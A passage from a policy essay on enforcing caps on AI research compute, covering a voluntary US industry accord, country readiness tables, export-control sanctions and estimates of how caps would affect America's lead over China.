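These are sensible arrangements, but the wording commits the companies to very little. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* applies a test from CFIUS, the American committee that reviews foreign investments. By law, CFIUS's agreements with companies to reduce security risks must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. In the accord, the companies say they "believe" that each "should" adopt the controls, and they use "will" only when they promise to meet regularly to set standards.

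The administration has since added some dates. On 3 December the companies agreed to set up the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have the board committees meet by then. From 1 January 2027, the public can at least ask whether each company has an auditor. But each company chooses its own auditor, and the accord sets no penalty for ignoring the auditor's findings.

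Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism. Companies may still face some indirect pressure to comply, because the Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices and might accuse a company of deceiving its customers if it publicly promised an audit and never held one. They also face pressure not to comply, because private plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits accusing them of coordinating to slow AI development, as Crowell & Moring report.

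Congress could turn some of this into law. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes a June 2026 draft bill that would require developers to hire an auditor licensed by CAISI. The auditor would judge whether a company's precautions were adequate as well as whether it followed its own plan. The draft didn't require companies to act on the auditor's advice, though an aide to one of its sponsors said the final bill would. The bill would make the external audit promised in the accord a legal requirement, but a compute cap would also need a numerical limit.

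### Three countries and six requirements

Whether a country is ready for a compute limit depends on six things: legal authority, an inventory of chips, access to them, auditors, sanctions and a way to revise the rules. The table applies this test to the United States, to countries such as Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates that host foreign-owned data centres, and to a country with neither developers nor large data centres.

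| Requirement | United States | Malaysia or the UAE | Country with neither | Available from abroad? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Reporting laws and export controls, but no clear power over research compute | Power over buildings, electricity and imports, but little over a foreign parent company | Power over imports | No |
| Inventory | Main developers known, no chip registry | Exporters' records, with disclosure planned in Malaysia | Customs and exporters' records | Mostly |
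| Access | Voluntary at AI companies | Officials can enter buildings, but important logs may be abroad | Hardly needed until chips arrive | Equipment and staff, but not the right to enter |
| Auditors | A few organisations, with no federal licence | Some available for hire | None needed yet | Yes, if someone local can check them |
| Sanctions | Working courts, but small penalties | Permits and power supply | Import bans | Suppliers can refuse more chips |
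| Revision | No agency has the job | Depends heavily on American rules | Depends on other countries | The number, but not public consent |

The United States has the most developers and expertise, but it still fails several parts of the test for a cap on research. It is much closer to meeting the requirements for a short, complete halt, because a halt would need fewer judgements about what each computing job was for.

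A country that hosts a data centre controls the building but often not the people who decide how to use it. Malaysia, for example, could inspect a data centre owned by an American cloud company and cut off its electricity if the company refused. But the customer using the chips might be in Singapore, with its researchers in China and the records of its computing jobs on a server in the United States. Malaysian officials would need help from at least one of those countries to find out what the chips were doing.

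The UAE has hired some of the necessary expertise. *Verifying The Stack* (2026), by the consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal, describes controls that the firm helped design at G42, an Emirati AI company. The firm recommends making independent overseers a permanent part of such projects. It acknowledges its commercial interest, and leaves others to settle how to accredit the overseers, prevent conflicts of interest and decide who is liable for mistakes. These are the difficult parts for a country with few specialists of its own. Peru also hired outside inspectors, but they were not enough when the companies they inspected owned the scales.

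A limit can work almost entirely from outside in a country with neither developers nor large data centres, as long as the limit is close to zero. If chip makers refuse to sell there and customs officers stop smuggled shipments, nobody there can train a large model. Outside enforcement is harder if the country wants some chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a global agency that would certify each country's AI regulations, and a ban on exporting advanced chips to countries without a certificate. Under this proposal, the country would need institutions to regulate AI before it could import advanced chips for its data centres.

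Christoph suggests a gentler approach, in which governments could use money from permit auctions to pay for auditors in countries that lack them, and could recognise one another's audits so that companies need not repeat inspections in every country. Norway gave Namibia similar help, which improved the counting of fish but didn't prevent the scandal over who received the fishing quotas.

Refusing to sell chips is the strongest sanction available from abroad, and it gets stronger with time. A country that can't buy any more keeps the chips it has, but if the world's stock quadruples every year, its share of the total falls by three-quarters each year. The threat is less useful against a single cheating company, because it also punishes everyone else in the country who needs chips. A government that relies on Washington for its compute rules also depends on decisions made elsewhere, and Washington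 could change those rules suddenly. When the American government shut down Fable 5, it hardly considered the effect on its allies, according to Leicht.

### If only one country has a cap

A company can avoid a national cap by moving research to its data centres abroad. Suppose it has a million H100-equivalents, 300,000 of them outside the United States. If American law limits capabilities R&D to 20% of the compute inside the country, the company can use 140,000 for research at home. If it also uses all its foreign chips for research, it has 440,000, more than twice what a 20% cap on its worldwide compute would allow. The United States could write the cap to cover the whole company, but auditors would then need access to the foreign data centres too.

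Foreign rivals are harder to deal with because they can continue their research without relocating. Two recent estimates suggest that the United States could slow down for some time without losing its lead over China.

Parrack, of the research group Forethought, starts from a roughly nine-to-one American advantage in total AI compute. He estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research about 1.9 times as fast. Speed increases less than compute because researchers can't do everything in parallel. An American company could therefore give up some compute and still keep pace.

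ChinaTalk compares models by release date and finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months. It cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress that the top American companies have 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. Chinese companies apparently make up half of that gap by training on the outputs of American models. They may gain more by copying methods and buying data after the price has fallen. ChinaTalk concludes that limiting American compute would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

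A rough calculation shows how much depends on the size of the cap. The table uses the imaginary company from Larsen and Dean's proposal, whose capabilities share starts at 66%, and assumes that Chinese companies don't reduce theirs. For Parrack's estimate, it assumes that speed keeps rising with compute in the same proportion. For ChinaTalk's, it spreads the 13 months evenly over each doubling of compute:

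months of lead lost = 13 × log(size of the cut) ÷ log(16)

| Cap on capabilities share | American research speed, with the Chinese company at 1 (Parrack) | Lead without copying (ChinaTalk) | Lead if copying recovers half |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| 20% | 1.03 | 7.4 months | 3.7 months |
| 15% | 0.89 | 6.1 months | 3.0 months |
| 5% | 0.51 | 0.9 months | About two weeks |

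With a 20% cap, the American company stays ahead on either estimate, but only barely on Parrack's. With a 5% cap, it would work at about half the speed of its Chinese competitor on Parrack's figures and would eventually fall behind. ChinaTalk's figures are more favorable to the United States mainly because they start from a ratio of 16 rather than 3.5. If 3.5 is right, the same formula gives a lead of only about six months without copying, and a 20% cap would eliminate nearly all of it.

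China could also combine its compute in one national project. If five American developers divided all of their country's compute equally, each would have only 1.8 times as much as that project, even before a cap. Smuggling or weaker export controls would reduce the advantage further.

The lead also depends on how much Chinese companies can still copy. Anthropic says its latest safeguards may have cut the data that copiers collect by 90–99%. If the safeguards hold, American companies will have a larger lead that they can use for safety work, but slowing their own research will do less to slow China's. ChinaTalk doubts that they will hold, because resellers offer access through other countries and customers can still see much of the models' work on code.

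These estimates apply only to the leading country. If France alone capped research compute, Mistral would fall further behind its American rivals, while American and Chinese research would continue much as before.
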